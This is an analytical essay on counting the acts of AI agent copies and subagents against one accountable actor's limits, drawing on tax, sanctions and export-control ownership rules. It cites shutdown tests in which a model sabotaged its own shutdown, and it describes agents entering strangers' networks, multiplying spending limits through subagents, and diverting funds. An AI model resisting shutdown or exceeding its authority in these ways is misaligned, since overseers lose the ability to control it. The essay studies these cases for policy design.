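# Attributing the actions of affiliates, copies and subagents to one accountable actor

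## Why a limit must say whose acts are counted together

An aggregation rule determines whose acts an authority adds together before comparing the total with a limit. Legislators and regulators have written such rules for taxes, share purchases, commodity trading, bank loans and exports, because people can try to get round a limit by acting through several companies, relatives or allies. People who build and regulate AI systems now face the same problem. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions such as buying things, sending emails or running code. One agent can run as several copies at once, and each copy can start further agents to do parts of its work.

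Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent spend 500 dollars a day. The agent runs as 4 copies and each copy starts 5 subagents, making 24 agents in all. If the limit applies to each agent separately, together they may spend 12,000 dollars a day without exceeding it. If each subagent starts 5 more, there are 124 agents, which may spend 62,000 dollars a day. In general, if each agent has a limit $L$ and there are $c$ copies, with every agent starting $b$ subagents down through $d$ levels, the permitted total is $L \cdot c \cdot (1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d)$. The company sets $L$, but if agents may start subagents as they see fit, they choose $b$ and $d$ and can therefore raise the total.

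Some real systems let an agent choose how many subagents to run. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system in which a parent agent writes a script that starts its subagents in parallel. The script sets their number, and there is no fixed cap. The model provider caps the tool calls an agent can make in one turn, but this does little to limit the number of subagents, because the agent can run the whole script with a single call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) covers systems built to run dozens or hundreds of subagents at once, and recommends a cap for each subagent plus a budget for the whole fleet.

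A cap on each subagent is no substitute for a budget on the whole fleet. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, proves this with a minimal example. Two agents share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing. Each checks correctly that it may spend 6, and together they spend 12. Further checks between the agents would not help, because neither can see the total. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) reports the same failure in a simulated fleet that makes purchases. With only a cap on each purchase and a rate limit, the fleet overshot its tolerance in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the tolerance on average. With an added check on the total, no run overshot. The figure of 2.4 depends on the caps chosen, and tight enough caps would have kept the fleet under its tolerance, but no check on a single purchase tracks the running total.

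Overruns also happen outside simulations. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents overran a budget, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. The full catalogue has 110 entries because it also includes feature requests and gaps that developers acknowledged. Of the 110, 11 concern one agent handing work to several others. Because Khan searched for failures, the catalogue shows that they recur but cannot show how common they are. The count of 11 is also approximate, because two raters agreed only moderately on how to classify the entries by cause.

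Business owners found this gap long before AI agents did. In an invented case, Ms Hale runs a British café with sales of 240,000 pounds a year. A British business must register for value added tax (VAT) once its yearly sales pass a threshold, which was 85,000 pounds until 2024. Hale splits the café into three companies, one each for breakfasts, lunches and evening meals, and each has yearly sales of 80,000 pounds. The kitchen, staff and owner are the same, but each company is under the threshold. *Better together?*, by Warren, explains why this is attractive: an owner with two entities gets two thresholds, and so 170,000 pounds of sales free of VAT.

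HMRC, the UK tax authority, leaves a genuine split of a business alone, but if it finds the split artificial, it can issue a direction that treats the parts as one business from a current date, according to the accountants' institute ICAEW (2023). An owner whose turnover drops may also ask to leave the VAT register, and HMRC's *Cancellation in particular cases* tells officers to wait until they are satisfied that the business has really divided. US tax law uses a more mechanical rule that adds together companies under common ownership.

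Hale at least had to form three companies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs* that starting a new instance of an AI model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. The number is rhetorical, but it is hard to dispute that starting an instance is easier. A legislator can perhaps tolerate a loophole that requires fees and paperwork, but one that requires only a line of code is harder to tolerate.

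Dividing the 500-dollar limit equally among the 24 agents gives each about 20.83 dollars, so none of them can make a single 100-dollar purchase. The total allowed also rises above 500 dollars as soon as a 25th agent starts with the same share. Counting every copy of a model together is too broad, because two unrelated firms may run the same model, and one firm's purchases would use up the other's allowance. The rule-writer therefore has to specify which agents' acts are counted together, and needs terms for doing so.

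### The basic terms

A limit is any rule that caps or forbids something. A simple ban, such as "do not email customers", still works when an agent is copied. If each of 24 agents obeys it, so does the group. A ban on combining two acts may fail, since one copy can draft a payment and another can approve it. A budget, which is a limited total of something countable such as money, calls, emails or risk, does not limit the group unless someone counts across the copies. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes the same distinction between permissions and budgets. Two subagents can hold the same narrow permission, but only one of them may use the last remaining unit of a budget.

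The principal is the person or organisation that a human or AI agent acts for. In the running example, it is the company. The accountable actor is the one whose limit the acts count against. This is often the principal, though Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity for the role. The group is everyone whose acts the aggregation rule adds together.

Rules that count companies together usually rely on control. The SEC, the US securities regulator, defines control in *§ 240.12b–2 Definitions* (2024) as the "power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a person, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. A company's affiliates are anyone who controls it, anyone it controls, and anyone under the same controller, directly or through intermediaries. Hale's three companies are affiliates of one another. Control can be hard to observe, so some rules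 also list signs of it. The signs in *§ 1508.905 Affiliate*, from the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), include interlocking management or ownership, shared interests among family members, and shared facilities and equipment.

An instance is one running session of a model, with its own context and task. Two instances are copies if they run the same model with the same or nearly the same instructions. A subagent is an AI agent that another AI agent starts or directs to do part of its task, and it may run on a different model from its parent. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, each subagent is a full agent that can plan, read and write files, run commands and search the web. It works in its own space without access to its parent's context or to the other subagents, so it cannot directly see what they have spent. A tool is a program or service that an agent calls for a particular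 operation, such as making a payment, and it has no task of its own. The distinction between a tool and a subagent is less clear when the service itself runs an agent.

A delegation tree consists of an agent, its subagents, their subagents and so on, all tracing back to one grant of authority. *Agent Contracts* (2026) budgets such a tree by having each parent divide its allowance among its children, so that the shares never add up to more than the parent had. Zhu and Wang point out that real delegation is often not a tree, because two branches may send their results to the same reviewer. The reviewer does not get two budgets as a result, since if both shares come from the same 500 dollars, adding them would count money that nobody granted.

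### A specification for one agent

The gap reappears in proposals to prove AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model predicts mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain those predictions are. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. Formally, a policy $\pi$ is the system's way of choosing actions from what it has seen and done so far, and $m$ is the world model. The specification assigns the pair $(\pi, m)$ a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates.

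That pair contains one policy, and any other agent appears only as part of the world that $m$ describes. Suppose the specification is "the agent spends at most 500 dollars a day". The verifier proves this for each of the four copies. All four proofs are correct, but together the copies may spend 2,000 dollars a day. The 20 subagents are even easier to miss, because starting a subagent does not count as spending.

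Even a world model that predicted the subagents' 12,000 dollars of purchases to the cent would not change the verdict, because the specification limits what "the agent" spends. Someone has to write down that the subagents' spending counts as the agent's. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects, which arguably include the purchases as effects of starting the subagents, but this requirement extends only to effects relevant to the specification.

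*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), for example, continues the programme by proposing agents that learn world models open to formal analysis. Work on language-model agents still mostly checks one agent at a time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe plans. It defines a plan as a sequence of one agent's actions, in which handing off a sub-task is a single action and what the subagent does afterwards is not included. It lists multi-agent verification among ten open problems, because checking each agent separately misses collusion, cascading failures and trust that agents pass along. Of the seven verification and enforcement systems it compares by safety domain, only one covers multi-agent safety even partially.

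### Doing, counting and answering

People often run three questions together: who did the act, against whose limit it counts, and who answers for it if something goes wrong.

Arbel and colleagues open with a scenario set in 2030. A user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in small open-source agents to probe nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the instance that approved the routing. Arbel and colleagues ask which AI acted and which human was in charge of it. They treat liability as a separate question. The person in charge must be identified first, and the law may or may not then hold that person liable.

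Counting an act toward a limit is separate from deciding who did it or who should answer for it. Suppose the 24 purchasing agents share a company budget of 500 dollars and have spent 400 when a subagent buys a software licence for 300. The subagent made the purchase, but it counts against the company's budget and takes the total to 700. That doesn't settle who should answer for the overrun, which could be the employee who switched off a check, the firm that supplied the agent, or the company itself. The 300 dollars still counts if the subagent shuts down a minute later, although investigators will then find it harder to trace the purchase and can hardly punish the subagent.

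US merger law counts people's holdings together even when nobody has done anything wrong. Under the rules of the FTC, the US competition agency, the "person" who may have to report a planned acquisition is the ultimate parent together with every entity it controls, and each spouse's holdings count as the other's. A man can therefore reach a filing threshold through shares his wife bought, even if he bought none himself. However, the FTC chose not to put two corporations in the same "person" just because the same foreign state controls them.

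Confusing the questions causes practical problems. A regulator who treats counting as an accusation will hesitate to add up the purchases of innocent affiliates, which can then together exceed the limit. The opposite mistake is to infer guilt from the total and punish a parent company for purchases it could not have prevented. HMRC's direction against Ms Hale avoids both mistakes because it counts her companies together from a current date and does not depend on punishing her for the split.

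Someone who writes such a rule first chooses the accountable actor, then decides which affiliates, allies, copies and subagents count with that actor and which are independent enough to keep their own allowance. The writer then has to put the group into the safety specification, arrange for one count across all its members, look for members who hide their connection, and decide who answers when the total exceeds the limit.

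## Choosing the accountable actor

Suppose an employee, Mr Costa, started the company's purchasing agent, which runs on a model the company rents from an AI developer. When one of the 24 agents buys a 300-dollar licence, the purchase could count against that instance, its delegation tree, the model, the company, Mr Costa or the developer. The choice determines how much total spending the 500-dollar limit allows, and who has to change something when the total is too high.

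### Six candidates

Instances are the easiest to count because the software already logs each session. But each new session starts with a new limit, which is how 500 dollars became 12,000. An instance can stop at its limit if its instructions require it, but only the people who write the instructions can change what the next instance does.

Counting by delegation tree avoids this. All 24 agents trace back to one grant of authority from Mr Costa, so a 25th agent adds nothing to the total. But if a colleague starts a purchasing agent of her own, the company has two trees and may spend 1,000 dollars. A tree also leaves out any outside service that its agents only consult. The agent at the top can start fewer subagents or give them less to spend, and Mr Costa can withdraw the whole grant.

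The model is a poor unit for spending limits, because unrelated firms would share one allowance and any subagent running on another developer's model would be left out. It is a better unit for faults that all its instances share. If a model tends to accept forged invoices, every firm that uses it has the same problem, and the developer can fix it for all of them by retraining.

Whether two AIs are "the same" depends on why someone is counting. One aspen grove in Utah has about 47,000 trunks growing from a single root system. A logger would count the trunks, but someone worried about root disease would count one tree. Two AI agents can share their weights (the numbers that training produces), their context, their memory or the rewards they received in training. None of this matters for a spending limit, because the money comes from the same account either way. It matters for a rule that payments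 over $100 need two independent approvals. If both approvers run on the same model, an invoice that fools one will probably fool the other, so they should count as one approver even if they have different prompts and share no memory.

The company is the obvious unit to hold accountable for spending, because purchases come out of its accounts, whichever employee, tree of agents or model made them, and it can cancel the passwords and payment cards it gives its agents. But it may not know about all of its agents. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) believe that staff in most organisations already use AI agents without approval and that directors are often unaware of it, though they give no figures.

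Treating the user as the accountable actor links the actions of a person who spreads one scheme over three AI services, when no single provider could see the whole scheme. But users may know little about what their agents are doing. In Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's story, for example, the householder tapped "Yes" to a faster internet connection and went to the kitchen. A user can refuse or reword a task, but usually has little control over how the agent carries it out.

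The developer can change every instance it hosts at once, by retraining the model or blocking a type of request. Counting all its customers' purchases against it would make no sense, since one limit would then cap a whole market's spending. The developer also loses control of a model once anyone can download it. It is still a natural choice for limits on dangerous abilities. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

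### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the home-network story contains. The assistant and its 17 copies make 18 instances, which could be one actor or 18. The story also includes the other company's model, the open-source agents, an Alexa device that coordinated the work, and MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service that supplied data. In one variant, nobody means any harm. In another, a stranger has tricked a different model into building a network of hijacked machines, and 15 open-source agents started by that model lay a trap for the assistant. An investigator with only the household's records might not be able to tell the variants apart.

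Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identity for connecting each act to a human principal. They compare it to the rules that make banks verify their customers' identities. Making this connection is difficult partly because records get lost, but also because anyone who uses or builds agents risks liability for them, which gives even people who mean no harm a reason to prefer untraceable agents.

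"Thick" identity means telling the AI agents themselves apart, by sorting instances, copies and subagents into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this too, because liability for humans is not enough. The human may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a human who can be sued and can pay may have been unable to prevent the harm. They argue that if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, a legal system that could punish only Walmart would be perverse, since the employee knew the plan and could have chosen not to kill. AI agents also make many decisions that no human reviews, and checking each one would cost more than the agent saves. The law should therefore be able to act on the agent directly, by taking away resources it needs for its goals.

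The example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates why actors must be grouped correctly. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as separate actors. But if each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to whatever Betty does and sign over her property so that no court can seize it. The law then has to treat them as a single actor and punish both. On this view, copies of an AI should be grouped together when they share the same goals and each is content for any of them to achieve those goals.

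Goals are hard to observe, however, and knowing which model an instance runs on may not reveal its goal, because instances of different models may share a goal and copies of one model may compete. Arbel and colleagues cite shutdown tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt added that the computer held the only copy of the model, resistance rose among the models that already resisted. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care what happens to their copies. This evidence is weak, because the models may have been reacting to the more dramatic prompt.

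### The A-corp

Their solution is a new legal entity that doesn't require anyone to inspect the goals. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners must disclose who they are. One or more AIs receive a secret digital key when the A-corp is created. Only acts signed with this key, or with a token that a keyholder has issued to grant narrower powers, count as acts of the A-corp. In the home-network story, the assistant could give one copy a token to inspect network settings and another a token to approve purchases of up to 100 dollars. A bank would check the signature and the token's scope, without needing to know how many AIs there are or whether it dealt with the same one yesterday.

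Every signed act belongs to the A-corp, which cannot defend itself by claiming that a subagent exceeded its authority. This helps an aggregation rule, because purchases by all 24 agents would count toward the A-corp's total. The A-corp would still need a budget and a check on the running total, because the tokens alone do not limit total spending. Twenty-four tokens for single purchases of 100 dollars allow 2,400 dollars of spending even if each agent buys only once.

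Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from ownership. An AI agent needs money and above all computing power to pursue any goal, and in their scheme the A-corp holds both. A keyholder that gives broad powers to an AI with other goals may lose everything. In their example, one instance has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance holds the key, so it lets the other book only the car to the airport, and extends its powers as trust grows. They accept that keyholders will make mistakes, but they expect A-corps whose managers work against each other to run out of money and disappear, leaving those whose managers share a coherent set of goals.

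### Would an A-corp hold together?

The argument is plausible for a keyholder that will need the A-corp's money next year. It is weaker for the many subagents with short tasks. If a subagent's task ends on Friday, the A-corp's bankruptcy the following Monday does not affect its goal.

Bankruptcy also removes only the worst cases. Suppose an A-corp makes a profit of 1,000 dollars a month, and ten of its subagents each divert 50 dollars to projects of their own. It still makes 500 dollars a month and survives. Stiff competition would leave less room for such waste, but it would not favour lawful A-corps over unlawful ones unless the authorities caught the unlawful ones often enough. Until they do, a coherent A-corp that makes its money by fraud may do very well.

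Arbel and colleagues accept part of this. They expect A-corps to hire AIs with different goals and to compensate them by letting them use some of the resources as they like, so the coherence they predict is mainly that of the managers. Their online simulation lets readers see language models respond to changed legal penalties. This is evidence that a model can react to incentives, but they report no experiment on whether many models that share funds come to act as one.

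Thick identity matters for deterring AIs, but counting their acts, for example to enforce a spending limit, requires only a reliable link between each act and one name. A signed purchase counts against the A-corp's budget even if its managers disagree about everything.

It also needs a limit on the number of names. Arbel and colleagues address the worry that AIs will set up a new A-corp for every instance in a footnote, where they answer that registration and capital would cost money and that splitting up this way would hamper the work. They note that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T does not get a new spending allowance with each subsidiary. If every A-corp had its own limit of 500 dollars a day, a second one would add 182,500 dollars of permitted spending a year, and a 1,000-dollar registration fee would not deter anyone who wanted to spend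 that much. Adding together the spending of all A-corps with the same owner would work better, and the disclosure of owners in their scheme would make this possible.

They answer other objections at more length. One is that they treat AIs like people. They reply that they need only predictable behaviour, and that an agent can respond to losing a resource without fear or desire. Another is that an AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to turn on people, and that an A-corp would help it get there. They reply that legal authorities can see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, that a lawful way to gain resources makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would defend the order they profit from. Confiscation is a weak remedy if the harm is sudden and very large. A third objection is that A-corps will control the economy. They reply that AI will earn much of the income anyway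 and that voters can tax and restrict A-corps, which assumes that voters keep the power to do so. They also promise to deal with A-corps that break down internally and with criminals who switch identities, but their replies do not return to either problem. Identity switching matters most here, because it would let an actor start again with an unused limit.

### Keeping people and firms responsible

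Other legal scholars would not make the AI the accountable actor. As Arbel and colleagues recount, Jack Balkin wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots cause benefits or injuries. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy agents. Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime.

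The best argument for this view is that a separate entity lets people shift blame and losses onto it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. An A-corp could give a similar argument legitimacy. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they invest. If an owner puts 10,000 dollars into an A-corp whose agents could do a million dollars of damage, the owner has little reason to supervise them closely.

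Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or hides a fraud. They add that making the owner pay deters nothing when the owner could not practicably have prevented the harm. This second claim is too strong, because a person who has to pay even for harm that no supervision could have prevented will run fewer agents, give them less money or buy insurance. Liability for humans therefore has more effect than they allow, although it influences an AI's own choices less directly than they would like.

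It fails altogether when no human or firm remains. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. The paper compares this agent to a ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. A court could similarly seize an ownerless agent's funds or halt its software. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI could face sanctions without gaining a vote. The ship analogy supports having a fallback when nobody else can answer for an agent, but not granting an agent its own allowance while its owner is alive and solvent.

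O'Keefe (2025) takes a middle position in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* He would impose legal duties on AI agents and leave open whether they should have any rights. One reason is that an employer is vicariously liable for an employee's act only if the act was a legal wrong. An AI agent without duties cannot commit a wrong, so the humans behind it could not be held liable on that basis. O'Keefe also suggests that courts may need a doctrine for when several instances of the same or similar models count as one actor, but he does not propose one.

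A bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026 would create "automated companies", run by AI and liable, with their own assets, for harm their agents cause. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would open the financial, economic and political systems to AI. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by the three inventors of the A-corp, replies that AI agents will enter those systems anyway, and that the only question is whether they do so anonymously. It faults the bill for requiring little more than a label in the company's name. Without keys, a registry and disclosure of owners, a victim cannot find out whose agents did the damage.

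Even so, the bill's most autonomous type of company needs a human representative to sign for it and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported in August that, after weeks of objections, the government had decided to change the bill, mainly the part on automated companies.

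The reply to Harari also leaves out the option of a legislature requiring every agent to act under a traceable name without making the agent, or a company it runs, a new legal person.

### One collection under one legal person

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which registers AI agents as legal objects, each tied to an identified legal person, such as a company. They call any agent that another agent creates a "replicant", whether it is a copy or a subagent with a different job. An agent and its replicants form a "collection", and all act under authority from the same responsible legal person.

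The company would decide in advance whether its purchasing agent may create replicants, how many, how many levels deep and on which models. Software outside the agent's control checks each replication against these terms before it happens. A permitted replicant gets its own entry in the register beneath its creator's, and it cannot have more permissions than its creator. The instrument that governs the collection also sets overall ceilings, so the company could apply its limit of 500 dollars a day to all 24 agents combined.

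AULA also limits the demands agents make on human attention. When the written terms do not settle whether an agent may do something, the software sends the proposed act to a responsible person for approval. Suppose each of the 24 agents may send ten requests a day and each request takes two minutes to read. The person would then have 240 requests to read, which would take eight hours, and would soon start approving them without looking. Blycha and colleagues therefore cap the rate of requests for the whole collection as well as for each agent. With a collective cap of 30 a day, the reading takes an hour however many replicants there are. If requests exceed the cap, the software narrows what the collection may do, or stops further replication, until the person has caught up. No agent may approve a request from a replicant it created, because the collection would then be checking itself.

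The cap protects the reader's time but cannot make anyone read carefully, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not address the quality of a human's judgment. They also concede that it does not stop someone from running a downloadable model on hardware elsewhere. Such a replicant would be unregistered, and the design relies on banks, airlines and other businesses to refuse to deal with it. Blycha and colleagues have not yet run the simulations needed to measure how much harm the design prevents.

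A collection also starts from one agent. If Mr Costa and his colleague each start a purchasing agent, the company has two collections, and a separate 500-dollar ceiling on each would again allow 1,000 dollars in total. The company would have to set one ceiling that covers both.

### Criteria for choosing

A good accountable actor has four properties: an outsider can trace acts to it, it can prevent the harm, it can pay, and nobody can easily create more of it. No candidate has all four for every kind of limit.

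| Candidate | Traceable | Able to prevent harm | Able to pay | Hard to multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | While logs last | Only while it runs | No | No |
| Delegation tree | If someone records each grant | Yes, through the top agent and the grantor | No | Only if new grants are restricted |
| Model | Mostly when hosted | Only through its developer | No | Fairly, though users can switch models |
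| Deploying company | Yes, except for unapproved agents | Yes, by limiting access and money | Usually | Partly |
| User | If the service checks identity | Partly, by choosing the task | Rarely for large harm | Yes for people, no for accounts |
| Developer | Mostly for hosted models | Yes for faults in the model | Usually | Fairly |
| A-corp | Yes, for signed acts | Perhaps, through its managers | Up to its assets | Only if owners' A-corps count together |

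When the rule is a budget, the difficulty of creating more actors should matter most, because a budget per actor means little if an actor can easily multiply. Ability to pay can matter less, since the party whose budget an act counts against need not be the one who pays damages. For the purchasing agent, this suggests making the company the accountable actor and giving each delegation tree a smaller budget within the company's, so that one employee's agents cannot use it all.

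Other limits call for other accountable actors, even within one incident. In the home-network story, a cap on household spending should apply to the householder, who can set it and notice when the money has gone. A ban on entering strangers' networks should apply to the company that supplied the assistant. The householder had no practical way to check how the assistant looked for a faster connection, but the company could have blocked the method for all its customers.

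Holding only the company accountable still leaves a loophole, because Mr Costa's employer can form a second company for a modest fee, as Ms Hale did with her café. The rule therefore has to treat the company, whoever controls it and anything else they control as one actor.

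## Grouping by ownership and control

If Mr Costa's employer forms a second company, the two have the same owner, and an aggregation rule can group them for that reason alone. Harder cases arise when the owner brings in a partner, sells some of the shares or puts the second company in a husband's name. For these, a legislator can set a percentage of shares at which companies count together, or have someone judge who really controls each company. A percentage is easier to apply than a judgment about control, but owners can also evade it more easily.

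### Controlled groups in US tax law

The United States taxes some companies that retain profits to help shareholders avoid tax on dividends. A credit lets a company build up $250,000 before this tax can apply, so an owner with three companies could otherwise build up $750,000. The Internal Revenue Code's *Limitation on accumulated earnings credit in the case of certain controlled corporations* therefore gives a "controlled group" of companies a single $250,000 credit to share, or $150,000 for some groups. Until Congress rewrote this provision in 2017, a group also had to share the lower brackets of corporate income tax.

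The Internal Revenue Code's *Definitions and special rules* contains two main tests for a controlled group. The parent-subsidiary test covers chains of companies. A company belongs to the group if other members together hold at least 80 percent of its votes or of the value of its shares. The parent must itself hold at least 80 percent of at least one other member. For example, if P owns 80 percent of Q and 30 percent of R, and Q owns 50 percent of R, all three form one group.

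The brother-sister test covers companies that have the same human owners but no parent company. Five or fewer people, estates or trusts must own more than half of each company, and the regulation from the Internal Revenue Service (2012) specifies that they must be the same five or fewer throughout. Each person's stake counts only as far as it is identical in every company. Suppose three unrelated people own all of companies X and Y:

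| Owner | Share of X | Share of Y | Identical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| June | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| Karim | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 85% |

If person $i$ owns a share $x_i$ of X and $y_i$ of Y, the identical ownership is

$$I = \sum_i \min(x_i, y_i).$$

Here it is 85 percent, so X and Y are one group and share one credit.

Identical ownership can be low even when the same people own all of both companies. If two partners own 90 and 10 percent of one company and 10 and 90 percent of another, their identical ownership is only 20 percent, counting each partner's smaller stake in the two companies, and each company keeps its own credit. This is reasonable if each partner runs one business and has a token stake in the other, but less reasonable if they run both businesses together and chose the split on a tax adviser's suggestion.

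Companies can also avoid being grouped by spreading ownership among more people, because the test counts the shares of at most five. If nine people own equal shares of both companies, any five of them hold 55.6 percent, which meets the test. With ten equal owners, any five hold exactly 50 percent, and the test requires more than that.

Until 2004 the companies also had to pass a second test, under which the five or fewer owners held at least 80 percent of each company. The Treasury's regulation let owners reach the 80 percent "singly or in combination", and the Supreme Court considered whether this was a reasonable reading of the statute in *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer Co.* (1982, published by FindLaw). According to a later Treasury notice in Tax Notes, the Court held that a person counts towards the 80 percent only if they own shares in every company of the group. If one person owned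 all of one company and 75 percent of another, and an outsider owned the remaining 25 percent, the Treasury would have counted both people's shares, which made up 100 percent of each company. Under the Court's ruling, the outsider's shares would not count, and the companies would be separate because 75 percent is below the threshold.

Congress dropped the 80 percent test for the shared credit in 2004, so these two companies would now share one credit. But it kept the test for other laws that borrow the definition, unless those laws provide otherwise. The same two companies can therefore be one group under one tax rule and separate companies under another. Legislators may want this, since they may want to be stricter about some benefits than others, but a rule-writer who uses the term "controlled group" needs to check which version of the definition applies.

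### Shares in other people's names

An owner can stay below any percentage threshold by putting shares in the name of a relative, a trust or another company. The Internal Revenue Code counters this with attribution, which treats one person as the owner of shares that someone else holds.

Suppose Ms Hale's café were American and her husband held all the shares in the company that serves evening meals. His shares would normally count as hers. An exception for couples who keep their businesses apart applies only if they meet four conditions. She must not directly own shares in his company. She must not manage it, work for it or sit on its board. No more than half of the company's income may come from passive sources such as rent and dividends. He must be free to sell his shares without restrictions that favour her or their children under 21. Hale runs the kitchen for all three companies, so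 she fails the second condition.

A parent counts as owning the shares of a child under 21, but counts as owning an adult child's shares only if the parent already has more than half of the company. A mother with 60 percent therefore also counts as owning her adult son's 40 percent, but a mother with exactly 50 percent does not own enough for her son's shares to count as hers. The list of relatives does not include brothers and sisters, so if Hale and her two adult sisters each owned one of the three companies outright, the companies would have no common ownership under the "brother-sister" test.

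Family attribution also stops after one step. A father's shares may count as his son's, but the son's wife is not then treated as owning them. Without this limit, a chain of marriages and births could link companies whose owners have never met.

Other clauses deal with owners who give up shares only on paper. An option to buy shares counts as the shares, so an owner who sells a stake but keeps the right to buy it back still counts as owning it. For the brother-sister test, anyone who owns at least 5 percent of a company also counts as owning a proportional part of the shares that company holds. Someone who owns 60 percent of a company that owns half of another therefore counts as owning 30 percent of the second.

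Once a parent company has at least half of a subsidiary, the calculation excludes shares that belong to the parent's officers. If the parent has 70 percent of the subsidiary and the parent's chief executive has the other 30, the parent has 70 out of the remaining 70, or 100 percent, which meets the 80 percent threshold.

The owner also cannot avoid the grouping by selling a company on 30 December and buying it back in January. Membership is tested on 31 December, but a company that was in the group for at least half of the earlier days of the year usually counts as a member even if it has left by then. A company that joined too late to reach half is excluded, even if it is in the group on that date.

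Anyone who borrows the percentages from tax law also needs clauses like these, which make up most of the text. The clauses are also narrow. The one on spouses doesn't cover unmarried couples, and the one on options doesn't cover a friend's informal promise to sell the shares back.

### The 50 percent rules

Sanctions officials use ownership for a different purpose, which is to extend a ban on dealing with one person to that person's companies. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of "blocked" persons, with whom Americans may not do business. If blocked persons own 50 percent or more of a company, directly or indirectly, the ban also covers the company, even if it is not on the list.

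OFAC adds together the stakes of different blocked persons. If one has 30 percent of a shipping company and another has 25, the total is 55 percent and nobody subject to the ban may deal with the company, even if the two owners have never spoken. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* explains that OFAC began adding stakes together in August 2014, when it reversed its earlier guidance on the Russia and Ukraine sanctions. Before that, a blocked owner with 60 percent could have freed a company from the ban by passing half of the stake to a blocked ally, since neither would then have had 50 percent alone.

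Export control was slower to group companies by ownership. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them certain goods. For years the restrictions covered a listed company and its branches, but not a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that a listed company could form a new company to receive the goods, and then form another after BIS had spent time and money listing the first.

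The new Affiliates Rule automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign entity in which listed entities together own at least 50 percent. BIS copied the threshold from OFAC, partly because exporters already had to check for it.

Ownership often runs through several layers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security traces it one layer at a time. If a company is restricted because of who owns it, the restrictions also extend to the entities it owns. Suppose a listed company L owns 50 percent of M, and M owns 50 percent of N. L's stake in M is enough to restrict M, and M's stake in N is then enough to restrict N, even though multiplying the two stakes gives L only a 25 percent interest in N. If L instead owns 49 percent of M, and M owns all of N, L has a 49 percent interest in N, but the rule covers neither M nor N.

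Multiplying the ownership shares at each layer shows how much of N's profit reaches L, which is a sensible measure if the concern is who benefits. If the concern is diverted goods, L's ability to get N to hand them over matters more, and half of the votes at each layer gives L a good chance of that. The method of tracing ownership should therefore depend on the harm.

An entity can also be restricted through more than one owner or group. If several listed companies together own half of it, BIS applies the strictest of their licence requirements, even if a licence exception covers one of the owners. The tax code instead places a company that falls into two controlled groups in only one of them, under regulations that say which. Both approaches suit their purpose, because two bans can apply to the same shipment without conflict, while charging the same dollar to two budgets would use up an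 allowance twice.

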